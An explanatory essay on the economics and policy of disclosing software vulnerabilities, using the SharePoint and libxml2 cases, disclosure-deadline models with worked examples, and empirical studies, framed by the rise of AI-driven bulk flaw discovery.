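# Disclosure incentives for software vulnerabilities found by AI at scale

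## How software flaws are reported and who bears the cost

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use to do something the program's owner did not permit. Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of passing information about a flaw from whoever found it (the finder) to whoever can repair it, and eventually to everyone who runs the software. Either a vendor or a maintainer makes the repair. A vendor is a company that ships the software and controls its source code. A maintainer is a person or group, often unpaid, that looks after an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Most disputes about disclosure concern timing, including who is told first, how long everyone else waits, and who does the work in the meantime.

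Software flaws are usually reported through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor or maintainer privately before telling the public. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who once led the Go programming language's security team, describes this as a trade in which the finder supplies scarce insight and keeps quiet, and the project owes a prompt answer and public credit. Valsorda thinks AI has undone the trade, because anyone, including attackers, can now get much the same insight from a language model, and the hard part is working out which findings are real. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that AI vulnerability reports are easy to generate but take hours to days each to process, and that few include a fix.

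### The route from discovery to installation

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between the people who find flaws and those who must fix them. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Practitioners call the third phase triage, which means deciding whether a finding is real, how serious it is and whether somebody has already reported it. The people who run the software are responsible for deployment, and a fix doesn't protect them until they install it. The wait between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap.

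Around the fifth phase, the flaw usually gets a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a free public list. The number lets a vendor's notice, a newspaper story and a company's scanning tool all refer to the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. In 2025 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, counted more than 460 of these authorities. An entry means that somebody has confirmed and published a flaw, not that anyone has used it in an attack.

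### A flaw in a proprietary product

In May 2025 Dinh Ho Anh Khoa, a researcher at the Vietnamese company Viettel, demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, at a hacking contest in Berlin. The prize was $100,000, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* (2025). Microsoft received the details privately. Only Microsoft could read the full source code and release an official fix, so it set the pace from then on.

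Microsoft keeps finders informed as their case progresses and lets them discuss the flaw once the case reaches "Complete". Microsoft's *Setting the standard for vulnerability response* explains that engineers test the fix before full release to check that it does not disrupt customers' work. Security firms in the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) receive early details of high-risk flaws so that their products can block attacks on customers who have yet to update. Most fixes go out together on the second Tuesday of the month, and Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) recommends that customers plan their deployments around that date.

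MAPP members received notices about SharePoint on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Trend Micro manager Dustin Childs in Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attacks began on 7 July, the day before Microsoft released a patch on 8 July. ProPublica reports that attackers found a way around the patch and Microsoft had to issue a second one. Childs thought the most likely explanation was that someone in the programme had used the advance information, but this suspicion is based mostly on the dates and nobody has proved it. Microsoft nonetheless cut back what it sends to member firms in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These firms now get a general written description without working demonstration code, according to Paganini (2025) in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft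 stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*.

The last phase, installing the fix, fell on only some customers. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fix Targets Attacks on SharePoint Zero Day* (2025) notes that the weakness affected organisations running their own SharePoint servers but not Microsoft's cloud version. Microsoft repairs its cloud services itself, immediately, but customers who run its software themselves have to install the updates. NSFOCUS (2026) counted 622 flaws in the July 2026 update, two of them already under attack. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) told customers to expect larger releases "for some time".

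### A flaw in a volunteer-run library

Libxml2 is an open-source library that reads XML, a common format for structured data. Apple, Google and Microsoft all build it into their operating systems. A security company's employee filed three reports about the library on 7 May 2025, according to *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025). In one, the employee described a flaw that could crash a program using the library and asked for a CVE number and an expected patch date, but did not include a patch.

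Nick Wellnhofer, libxml2's sole maintainer and an unpaid volunteer, was spending several hours a week on security reports. Wellnhofer could not assign CVE numbers because libxml2 was not a numbering authority. Wellnhofer had also already fixed about a hundred similar bugs and did not consider them critical to security. The project appears to have received $11,000 since setting up a way to accept sponsorship, $10,000 of it from Google. The next day Wellnhofer announced an end to embargoes, the periods in which those who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret while somebody prepares a fix. Libxml2 would treat security reports like any other bug report, making them public on arrival and fixing the flaws when someone had time. Michael Catanzaro, a contributor to the GNOME desktop project, which hosts libxml2, worried that attackers would use the published flaws. Wellnhofer replied that the library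 had never been good enough for mainstream browsers and operating systems, and that the companies using it there should improve or replace it.

Two new maintainers joined the libxml2 library in December 2025, and one of them, Chavero, announced the news on a mailing list of the PostgreSQL database project. In a notice discussed in the same thread, *libxml2 video about its abandonment*, they told users that the developers are volunteers who will work on the issues they want to. Version 2.15.4 came out in September 2026 with a list of security fixes. James (2026), in *Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4*, relayed the one-line entries to a security mailing list and added that he had no further information. Everyone who ships a copy of the library has to judge from such entries which fixes are urgent and merge the changes into their own version, which can be slow. A reader commenting under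 Brockmeier's article compared Apple's published copy with the release it derives from, by then three years old, and found 448 kilobytes of differences, most of them unexplained. Apple's changes were public, but in a form an overstretched maintainer could hardly use.

Open-source projects with more maintainers can run the full process. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes seven experienced maintainers who received three or four reports a week and dismissed most of them. For each valid report, they agreed on a severity rating with the finder, wrote the patch and a detailed advisory, assigned the CVE number themselves, and warned operating-system distributors about a week before release. Only two of about eighty flaws confirmed in five years were rated above "medium". curl now asks finders to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly and keeps only the serious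 ones private, which moves it some way towards Wellnhofer's position. It also no longer offers a reward.

The two routes differ in who can see and change the code and in who pays for the work. Anyone, including an attacker, can read libxml2's source and see when a repair is made. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for security flaws, treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even when it isn't marked as a security change. Anyone can also write a repair, though hardly anyone does. Microsoft's customers pay for its security staff through the price of the product, whereas the companies that depend on libxml2 paid next to nothing for the hours of work their use created.

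### Where the deadlines came from

Companies once answered well-meant reports of software flaws with legal threats. Valsorda credits the full disclosure movement, whose members published flaws without waiting for the vendor, with making the industry see that these threats were counterproductive. CERT/CC adopted a compromise in October 2000. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with earlier or later dates for cases such as active exploitation. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would still not publish code showing how to exploit a flaw. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day period.

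Google's researchers had spent over a decade letting vendors choose when flaws were disclosed. According to Google's Project Zero, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. It therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, later adding up to 14 more if a fix was nearly ready. When a fix arrives in time, the team now waits a further 30 days before publishing, so that users can install it. By July 2025 it had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch available, which means that vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of them. This shows that vendors can work to such a deadline, but not how many would have been as quick without one, because Project Zero had no comparison group.

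In 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of announcing, within a week of each report, which vendor has received it, for which product, and when the 90-day disclosure deadline expires. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, said the reason was the "upstream patch gap", in which a library's developers may have a fix ready well before the companies that build on the library ship it. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page still showed 90-day deadlines in November 2026, though other finders had by then moved to shorter deadlines.

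### What each party stands to gain or lose

A finder who reports a flaw gets credit, sometimes money, and a CVE number to show employers or clients, but reporting takes time and is often frustrating. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research in which finders complain of slow replies and disputes over severity. It also examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports. A finder who stays silent suffers no visible harm and can still use the flaw or sell it. A finder who waits gives the vendor more time, but someone with worse intentions may find the same flaw.

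Piao and colleagues note that reward programmes for vulnerability reports often cost vendors less than in-house security work. Once a vendor has a private report, though, it has an incentive to delay the fix, because it must do the engineering work while the risk falls on customers who do not know about the flaw. Some delay is defensible. Microsoft, answering a critic who had called its handling of a five-month repair negligent, described "a delicate balance between speed and safety" in ITPro's *Microsoft defends “negligent” security approach that prolonged vulnerability fix for five months*. The bypassed SharePoint patch shows the danger of an incomplete fix, although Microsoft had had since May to prepare it. A vendor can also avoid embarrassment by fixing a flaw without announcing it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*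 (2026), written with four other agencies, advises against this, partly because users are far less likely to install a fix when they have not been told what it is for.

Maintainers have no revenue to protect. A report gives them work, and they face shame if they ignore it. Valsorda thinks that shame is deserved, at least under the old arrangement. Maintainers are often slow only because they are volunteers with jobs and families. The programmer Mike Hoye has proposed that projects post their terms in advance, on the principle that "access to code is no promise of access to people".

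Users have the simplest interest and the least say in how flaws are disclosed. They want a flaw kept secret until a fix exists and full information afterwards. They have to install the fix, and they bear the losses if it comes late.

Publishing a software flaw helps some attackers and hurts others. Attackers who do not know of the flaw can learn about it from a leak or by studying the patch before users install it. Those who already know of it benefit while it stays secret, and Project Zero argues that the risk of detection rises quickly for anyone who uses a flaw after it becomes public.

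Governments have several roles in vulnerability disclosure. They run vulnerable systems (the SharePoint attackers reportedly breached at least two US federal agencies) and fund disclosure coordinators. Some also break into other countries' computers, and Microsoft attributed the SharePoint attacks to groups linked to China. An agency that learns of every flaw early could use the knowledge for defence or intrusion, and a finder deciding whether to report a flaw cannot check which.

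### Why a flaw is not a breach

Proposals for reporting duties often borrow from breach notification laws, which require an organisation to tell affected people or authorities after data has been exposed. The analogy is imperfect because a flaw report can help attackers more than a breach notice does. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about flaws in AI systems themselves, defines an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A breach is an incident in which the thief already has the data, so the notice gives the thief little, and the victims can change their passwords. A flaw report describes a way in that still works, and CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* warns that knowledge of a flaw can help adversaries when the people running the software have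 no means of removing the risk.

Each extra recipient of a flaw report adds some danger, whereas an extra recipient of a breach notice adds little or none. The CISA guide observes that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, even by accident, and that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw on their own. Project Zero argues that disclosing a few unpatched flaws changes little in the short term, because turning one of its reports into a practical attack takes substantial further work, and anyone able to do that work could find or obtain other flaws anyway. This argument depends on the number of such disclosures staying small and the work staying difficult.

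A breach law binds the organisation that held the data, whereas a duty to report flaws may bind a finder who neither wrote the software nor runs it.

### Five separate duties

"Reporting" can therefore mean any of five things, and a rule that requires one need not require the rest.

- To tell the maintainer: the finder passes the flaw privately to whoever can repair it, whether a volunteer or a commercial vendor.
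- To tell an authority: the finder, vendor or maintainer reports it to a government body or an official coordinator. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a French law of 2016 that protects good-faith finders who report to the national cybersecurity agency and to nobody else.
- To tell the public: someone publishes the flaw itself, normally with a CVE number, when a fix is out or a deadline has passed.
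- To publish totals: a finder or vendor gives counts of flaws found, reported and repaired, without describing any of them. Project Zero's running list of pending reports comes close, though it also names vendors and products.
- To help with repair: the finder contributes a patch, testing, staff or money. Project Zero often suggests a patch and stays to check the result, since first attempts have sometimes been incomplete or have introduced a new flaw.

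Offering a patch helps only if someone applies it. For *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025), researchers traced one kind of flaw across projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, notified maintainers and offered patches. Only 14% of the notified projects fixed the flaw. Many projects no longer had an active maintainer, and the researchers did not notify most of the unpopular or abandoned ones, partly because a public notice about a flaw that nobody will fix mainly informs attackers.

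## Economic models of when to disclose a flaw

Economists have been modelling vulnerability disclosure since the mid-2000s, a few years after CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule. Most of their models cover only one of the five duties, telling the public, and focus on how long to wait before doing so. Reporting to authorities and sharing between firms have separate literatures. The usual method is game theory. The modeller assigns each party its costs and choices, works out what each would do if it expected the others to act in their own interest, and then adds up everyone's losses. These models should not be used to set an exact number of days, but they help show which facts determine whether a deadline is useful, and AI has changed several of those facts.

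### Why a vendor patches late

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents the model that bears most directly on deadlines. A social planner, standing in for a body such as CERT/CC, sets a protected period, the time the vendor has before the flaw becomes public. The vendor then decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor more, but waiting increases users' losses because attackers have longer to find and use the flaw. The vendor bears only part of these losses, through lost sales and a worse reputation. The paper finds that such a vendor typically patches later than would be best for everyone, and that the planner should shorten the protected period to speed up the patch.

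Let C(t) be the cost of having a fix ready by day t, which falls as t grows, and L(t) the users' losses up to that day, which rise. The best day for society minimises C(t) + L(t). The vendor instead minimises C(t) + λL(t), where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the users' losses that it bears. In both cases, it is worth waiting as long as another day saves more in engineering than it adds in losses, but the vendor waits longer because it counts only a fraction of the added losses.

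Suppose that halving the time to a fix doubles its cost, and that users lose the same amount every day until the fix arrives. A vendor that bears a share λ of those losses will then take 1/√λ times as long as is best for society. If it bears a quarter of them, it takes twice as long, say 80 days instead of 40. Now suppose the planner promises to publish the flaw on day 40, and that publication quadruples users' daily loss until the patch arrives. After day 40, the vendor's quarter share would equal the entire daily loss before publication, so it would no longer benefit from waiting. It therefore finishes on day 40, and the flaw never becomes public without a fix.

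In the same example, a deadline can be too short. If publication only doubles the daily loss, the vendor will miss the day-40 deadline and finish around day 57, leaving the flaw public and unfixed for about 17 days. The total of engineering costs and user losses is then slightly higher than with no deadline. With a day-57 deadline, the vendor would finish on the same day, but the flaw would not be public before the fix. In this simple version, the best deadline is the shortest one the vendor will choose to meet, as long as it is no earlier than the best fix date for society.

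A law making vendors liable for users' losses would raise λ, the share of those losses that vendors bear. A disclosure deadline leaves λ unchanged but increases the losses users would suffer if the vendor failed to patch in time. Because this puts the users it is meant to protect at risk, a deadline is worthwhile only if finders rarely have to publish an unpatched flaw, which has been Google Project Zero's experience.

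Arora and colleagues extend the model in two ways. In one, the share of users who install a patch depends on its quality, which the vendor chooses. More time does not always produce a better patch, which weakens the vendors' usual case for long windows. In the other, some users can protect themselves before a patch exists through a workaround, such as switching off the affected feature. This strengthens the planner's position and supports a shorter window, but it can also raise total losses because users who cannot apply the workaround remain exposed to attackers. *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (Guo, Yang and Babar, 2020) reports that numerical simulations by Arora's group suggested that instant disclosure was worse than allowing some delay.

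Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, are less sure that the threat of disclosure is what makes vendors patch. They find that the policy that minimises social loss depends on the risk before and after disclosure, users' losses and patching costs, and the vendor's own incentive to patch. With one vendor, the best policy always produces a patch, but it sometimes sets no time limit, because a deadline would only rush a vendor that would have patched anyway.

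In their model with several vendors, when one flaw affects many products, as a flaw in libxml2 does, the best policy cannot guarantee that every vendor will release a patch. When all of them do, the best common window falls between the windows that would suit each vendor alone, so a coordinator should not simply wait for the slowest. They also find that warning selected users before a patch exists does not necessarily reduce total losses. Microsoft's MAPP programme, which briefs security firms ahead of a patch, is similar, and the SharePoint attacks illustrate what might go wrong.

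### Customers who do not update

*Network Security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) models the risk that remains after a patch is released, which the protected-period models leave out. In the paper, a firm discovers a flaw in software it has already sold. Releasing an update protects the customers who install it, but also helps attackers work out how to attack those who don't. The firm has to weigh these effects when deciding whether to announce the flaw.

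As a simplified example, suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of finding and using the flaw against a given customer if the firm says nothing, and a 30% chance against an unpatched customer once an update has drawn attention to it. If 60% of customers install the update, the other 40% face the higher risk, and the average risk across all customers is 12%, so silence would have been safer. If 70% install it, the average falls to 9% and disclosure is safer. A rule that made vendors disclose every flaw would therefore help in markets where enough customers update and do harm in others. It would also shift harm from careful customers to careless or understaffed ones.

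The result changes if attackers are good at finding flaws unaided. Raising the 10% in this example to 25% makes disclosure the better choice even if only 60% of customers update. An undated paper from the Salem Center, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, reaches a similar conclusion in a game between vendors, users and a single hacker: disclosure through updates can be the best policy only when it costs the hacker little to search for unknown flaws. An update reveals a flaw to the hacker, but this matters less if the hacker could cheaply have found one anyway. Cheap AI discovery therefore strengthens the case for publishing a flaw once a fix exists, at least for software whose users install fixes.

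### Finders who use the software themselves

The finder in these models is either absent or a neutral official. Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *To Disclose or Not?*, instead give the decision to the software's users, who want only to limit their own losses. They show that publishing a flaw in full on an open forum can be an equilibrium, meaning that no user would do better by acting differently given what the others do. People who publish flaws therefore need not be reckless or vain. A user who keeps quiet is exposed for as long as the vendor does nothing, and cannot know who else has found the same flaw. An earlier version of the paper, *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, adds that the option to disclose lets individual users reduce their expected losses, and that this improves overall welfare under certain conditions.

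Nizovtsev and Thursby also study users who threaten to disclose after a grace period and users who write their own fixes. In their model, welfare improves further if users can develop fixes without too much effort, which is more likely when they know the software's internals well. They count this as an argument for open source. The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on users being able to write fixes that easily. Users may also write code that is of little use to anyone else, as Apple's changes to libxml2 showed. AI tools make it easier to draft a fix, but they are less help to the maintainer who has to check it, decide whether it breaks something and merge it.

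### Paying for flaws

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) examines whether a market that pays finders could do the job of a coordinator. It compares an intermediary like CERT/CC, which takes reports from volunteers, pays nothing and warns everybody, with a firm that buys flaws from finders and gives protective information to its subscribers. Payment draws out more flaws, but an unregulated firm has an incentive to let the information leak, because a leak exposes non-subscribers and so gives them a reason to subscribe. The unregulated market therefore almost always does worse than the CERT/CC-style intermediary. The market improves if the firm cannot leak or chooses not to, but a publicly funded buyer always does better than the market.

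Guo and colleagues try to design a buyer with no profit motive. A group of organisations shares the price of one flaw, and those who pay nothing still receive the information, but later. This delay gives organisations a reason to pay. In one example, four organisations value immediate knowledge of the flaw at 0.9, 0.8, 0.26 and 0.26 times its price. The first two will pay half each if the other two have to wait until 62.5% of the flaw's useful life has passed. With a shorter wait, the second would rather wait too and pay nothing. But the second could lie and claim to value the flaw at only 0.26 times its price, in which case all four pay a quarter. The scheme Guo and colleagues settle on removes the incentive to lie, and its longest delay is at most four times that of a benchmark scheme. So even a buyer acting for the public has to leave some people unprotected for a while to raise the money.

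The most common market today is the bug bounty, a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws privately. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, model it as a race. The vendor first chooses when to release its product and how much to pay for severe and for minor flaws. Ethical and malicious hackers then decide how hard to search for the remaining flaws, and only the first to find a severe flaw gets anything. An ethical winner receives the bounty and some reputation, while a malicious winner receives the expected proceeds from ransom, stolen data or resale.

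In equilibrium, a hacker's effort on severe flaws equals the chance that one remains times the prize, divided by the product of the hacker's search cost and the number of hackers competing. Which side wins depends on the gap between the ethical hackers' ratio of reward to search cost and the malicious hackers' ratio of expected takings to search cost. If these ratios are equal, each side wins in proportion to its numbers, so 30 ethical hackers would beat 20 malicious ones to a severe flaw 60% of the time. A higher bounty improves the ethical hackers' odds further. Because each hacker puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows, a vendor running a private programme should invite fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects.

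Gal-Or and colleagues find that a bounty programme, when feasible, raises the vendor's expected profit. It shifts some severe discoveries from malicious to ethical hackers, and it pays only finders who report privately, which protects the vendor from uncontrolled publication. Private reporting benefits the vendor more clearly than it benefits users, who may be exposed without knowing it. The analysis covers vendors' incentives, not what would be best for society. In the model, a vendor with a bounty programme also releases its product earlier, but in practice this depends on having staff to check reports and ship fixes safely.

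In the paper's model, if AI lowers the cost of searching equally for both sides, the race gets faster but its logic stays the same. If AI helps attackers more, vendors have to pay higher bounties, and bounty programmes work under fewer conditions. In both cases, reports still have to be verified and duplicates weeded out, and that work grows when AI tools produce many poor reports. Higher bounties would then attract more reports, which vendors and maintainers already lack the time to read.

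### How rediscovery changes the value of waiting

Every model that allows a period of secrecy depends on how likely an attacker is to find the flaw independently. Gal-Or and colleagues point out that the race in their model behaves much like one with exponentially distributed discovery times, in which a searcher who has not yet succeeded has the same chance of succeeding each day. This distribution also gives a simple way to estimate the risk of a disclosure window.

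Take this as an illustration. An attacker rediscovers the flaw at a rate of r per day, and the fix arrives on day t. The chance that the attacker already knows the flaw on day s is 1 − e^(−rs). Adding this up over all the days until the fix gives the expected number of days on which an attacker knows the flaw and users have no fix:

t − (1 − e^(−rt))/r

| Day of the fix | One rediscovery per 1,000 days on average | One rediscovery per 60 days on average |
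|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.4 days | 6.4 days |
| 45 | 1.0 days | 13.3 days |
| 90 | 3.9 days | 43.4 days |

When rediscovery is rare, a 90-day window exposes users to about four days of danger, a small risk to accept for a well-tested patch. When rediscovery happens once in two months on average, the same window exposes them to 43 days. Cutting the window to 30 days removes about three and a half dangerous days in the first case and 37 in the second. A finder who thinks rediscovery has become more common has a good reason to want shorter deadlines, but studies of actual rediscovery rates disagree enough that finders can reasonably hold different views about how common rediscovery is now.

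The table leaves out the patch gap, the time users take to install a fix. If that takes another 30 days and, in the worst case, attackers learn the flaw from the patch on the day it comes out, the 90-day totals rise to about 34 and 73 days. When rediscovery is rare, nearly all the danger comes after the fix, so a vendor would do more good by getting customers to update sooner than by developing the fix a few weeks faster. When rediscovery is more common, both faster updates and faster development matter.

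More importantly, the table assumes that a fix arrives on whatever day somebody chooses. This is reasonable when a company is putting off a fix, but not when a maintainer has a backlog.

### Lack of effort and lack of capacity

A repair may be late because the people responsible could finish it sooner but prefer not to, which is the case Arora and colleagues analyse, or because they are already doing all they can. A deadline changes their incentives but does not directly give them more working hours.

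As a second example, suppose an AI system finds forty flaws in one project, whose maintainer can fix ten a month and releases the fixes at the end of each month. Under one policy, the finder reports all forty at once and publishes whatever is still unfixed on day 30. Attackers then use every flaw published without a fix. Under the other policy, the finder reports ten a month and keeps the rest private. In both cases, attackers have a 5% chance each month of rediscovering any given unfixed flaw.

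Publishing at day 30 exposes the thirty unfixed flaws and, on average, 0.5 of the ten that the maintainer fixed in time, for a total of 30.5. If ten flaws are sent each month instead, the four batches wait one, two, three and four months, and each flaw in them has a 5%, 9.8%, 14.3% or 18.5% chance of rediscovery, respectively. This exposes about 4.8 flaws on average. The deadline therefore exposes more than six times as many flaws and produces no extra fixes.

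If the monthly chance of rediscovery is 50%, the totals are 35 and 30.6. Patience is still better, but not by much, because attackers find most of the flaws while those flaws wait to be fixed. The table below adds two cases under the same assumptions. In one, the finder gives the project enough help to fix twenty a month. In the other, a better-staffed project is able to fix all forty in a month and does so because of a deadline.

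| Case | Flaws exposed, 5% monthly rediscovery | Flaws exposed, 50% monthly rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ten fixes a month, all unfixed flaws published at day 30 | 30.5 | 35 |
| Ten fixes a month, ten reports sent a month | 4.8 | 30.6 |
| Twenty fixes a month with the finder's help, no publication | 3.0 | 25 |
| Forty fixes in the first month, prompted by a deadline | 2 | 20 |

If the well-staffed project would otherwise have fixed only ten flaws a month, the deadline cuts the number of exposed flaws from 4.8 to 2 when rediscovery is rare, and from 30.6 to 20 when it is common. A deadline therefore helps when a project could work faster than it does, but hurts when the project is already at capacity. The harm shrinks as rediscovery rises, because secrecy protects less, but in this example it never turns into a benefit. When rediscovery is common, more repair work makes the real difference,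 and a finder who can produce forty flaws may well be able to pay for some of it.

The comparison depends on the severe assumption that attackers use every published flaw. At 5% monthly rediscovery, publishing breaks even only if attackers use fewer than about one in ten of the published flaws that they had not already found. At 50%, the figure is about seven in ten. Publication could lower the proportion used if users applied workarounds, or if outsiders contributed patches, as Nizovtsev and Thursby hope. Some outsiders might do so for a popular library. Google Project Zero argues that most published flaws take substantial work to turn into an attack, which would also keep the proportion down, although the AI tools that find flaws may reduce that work too.

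Outsiders also find it hard to tell the two conditions apart. A large vendor that says it has no capacity could usually hire someone, so its shortage is a decision about money. Nick Wellnhofer, who worked on libxml2 unpaid, did not have that choice. Publishing flaws in a volunteer's library may put pressure on the rich companies that ship it and so create capacity indirectly, perhaps over a year or two. But users are exposed in the meantime, and the pressure reaches the volunteer before it reaches anyone with a budget.

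### Assumptions that AI discovery breaks

The classic disclosure models, including the 2008 planner model, consider one flaw at a time. Each flaw has its own deadline, and the cost of fixing it does not depend on how many others are waiting. But when a maintainer has forty flaws to fix, every hour spent on one delays the rest. Separate deadlines then push the maintainer to fix flaws in order of arrival, even if the worst one arrived thirty-seventh. Companies face this problem as well as volunteers, since a single Microsoft update can now cover hundreds of flaws. A finder who reports in bulk needs to say which findings matter most and limit how many have deadlines running at once.

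They also assume that a paid vendor maintains the software. A vendor loses sales when users suffer, so λ is above zero and a threat to users is partly a threat to the vendor. A volunteer has no sales to lose. The models also don't let the vendor quit, while a volunteer can quit at any time. Wellnhofer partially quit when he refused embargoes. Pressure that would make a company patch faster may leave a volunteer-run library with nobody to fix the current flaw or any later one.

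Long disclosure windows make sense when rediscovery is rare, and they made more sense when finding a flaw took one expert's unusual insight. If Valsorda is right that such insight is no longer scarce, then how a flaw was found is evidence about r. If a widely available model finds a flaw on most attempts, attackers probably have it already or will soon. A flaw that took a specialist team and an unreleased model to find is more likely to stay hidden, at least until similar models come out. It is hard to justify the same window for both, and the finder is in the best position to tell them apart because it can rerun the search and count how often the flaw appears.

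AI may also shorten the time needed to repair a flaw. Gal-Or and colleagues note that if repair became nearly instant, the private period would shrink to almost nothing, leaving the vendor little to control. They also note that AI can speed up drafting patches while adding to the work of checking them. If checking takes most of the time, faster drafting alone would bring the fix date forward very little.

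## Measurements of how vendors and attackers respond to disclosure

The economic models depend on quantities such as how much faster vendors fix a flaw once it is public and how many attacks publication causes. Economists' best attempts to measure these effects use data from before 2008, when many customers installed updates by hand and few vendors paid for reports. The directions of the effects they found are probably more reliable today than the sizes. Separate, more recent studies cover how often flaws are rediscovered, which the models also depend on.

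### Vendors' patches and share prices

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) is the main study of how vendors respond to disclosure. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website where finders often published flaws without waiting for the vendor, and estimated the chance that a patch would appear on any given day. Publishing the flaw made that chance nearly two and a half times as high. If a vendor with a private report had a 1% chance of finishing a patch each day, publication would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

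Open-source projects patched sooner than proprietary vendors. However, only fairly well-known projects appear in these records, so the difference may not hold for lesser-known ones.

Finders do not choose at random which flaws to publish early, which weakens the study's estimate. A finder who goes public because the vendor ignored a report adds a slow vendor to the sample, which makes publication look less effective than it is. A flaw that leaks when the fix is nearly ready makes it look more effective. The study also measures the effect of publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work through the threat of publication. The estimate is also a poor guide to how a maintainer who is already at capacity would respond.

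Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, used data from the US National Vulnerability Database, government notices and vendors' websites. They found that vendors patched flaws that exposed or corrupted data faster than flaws that only knocked a system offline, and faster still under pressure from legislation. This is some evidence that a legal duty could change vendors' behaviour.

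In *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019) studied 2,470 flaws that Google fixed in its Android phone software between August 2015 and January 2019. For 94% of them, the patch came out no later than the month the flaw appeared in public databases, so by this measure coordinated disclosure had become routine.

More than half of the flaws in the same study came from components that others maintain, namely the Linux kernel and software from the chipmaker Qualcomm. Google's bulletins included those fixes an average of 325 days after the Linux developers had written theirs and 308 days after Qualcomm had. In the meantime, anyone could have seen many of the fixes in the source repositories. If a public source-code patch counts as disclosure, as Google Project Zero says it usually does, the 94% figure is far too high.

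Investors also react to disclosure. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal 2005, final version 2007) compared vendors' share prices around the day of an announcement with prices predicted from the wider market's movements. The average vendor lost about 0.6% of its value. The loss was larger when no patch was available or the flaw was severe. In terms of the earlier planner model, the vendor's share of users' losses (λ) is above zero, and publishing without a patch raises the cost of delay.

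The effect is small, though. Share prices often move by more than 0.6% on an ordinary day, so the effect is visible only in the average over many announcements. Most of those announcements came from the press, which rarely covers minor flaws. Investors also seem unlikely to lower a company's valuation for each of several hundred flaws in one monthly update.

### Attacks after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, tried to count attacks directly with 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic reaching them is suspect. They chose 328 known flaws at random from a public database and checked nine periods of five to seven days, between November 2002 and December 2003, for traffic matching the signature of an attack on each flaw.

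To separate the effect of publication from general fluctuations in attacks, they compared the change in attacks on a newly published flaw with the change over the same period for flaws that were still secret. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, added 0.25, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

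These numbers are fragile. When Arora and colleagues ran a regression on the same data, releasing a patch for a known flaw appeared to add 0.17 attacks a day. In another, which accounted for the passage of time, a patch appeared to remove about 31 a day, which is hard to believe when the average flaw in the sample drew less than one. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws, so a few heavily attacked ones drive the results. The researchers also note that honeypots over-represent trivial attacks and that their data cover attempted attacks but not losses.

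Their most useful finding is that the first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after one was published without a patch. They conclude that patches give attackers new information. The difference could also arise because vendors hurried to patch the flaws that attackers most wanted.

Nine years later, a much larger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws they had first reported privately. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. Attacks on the immediately published flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

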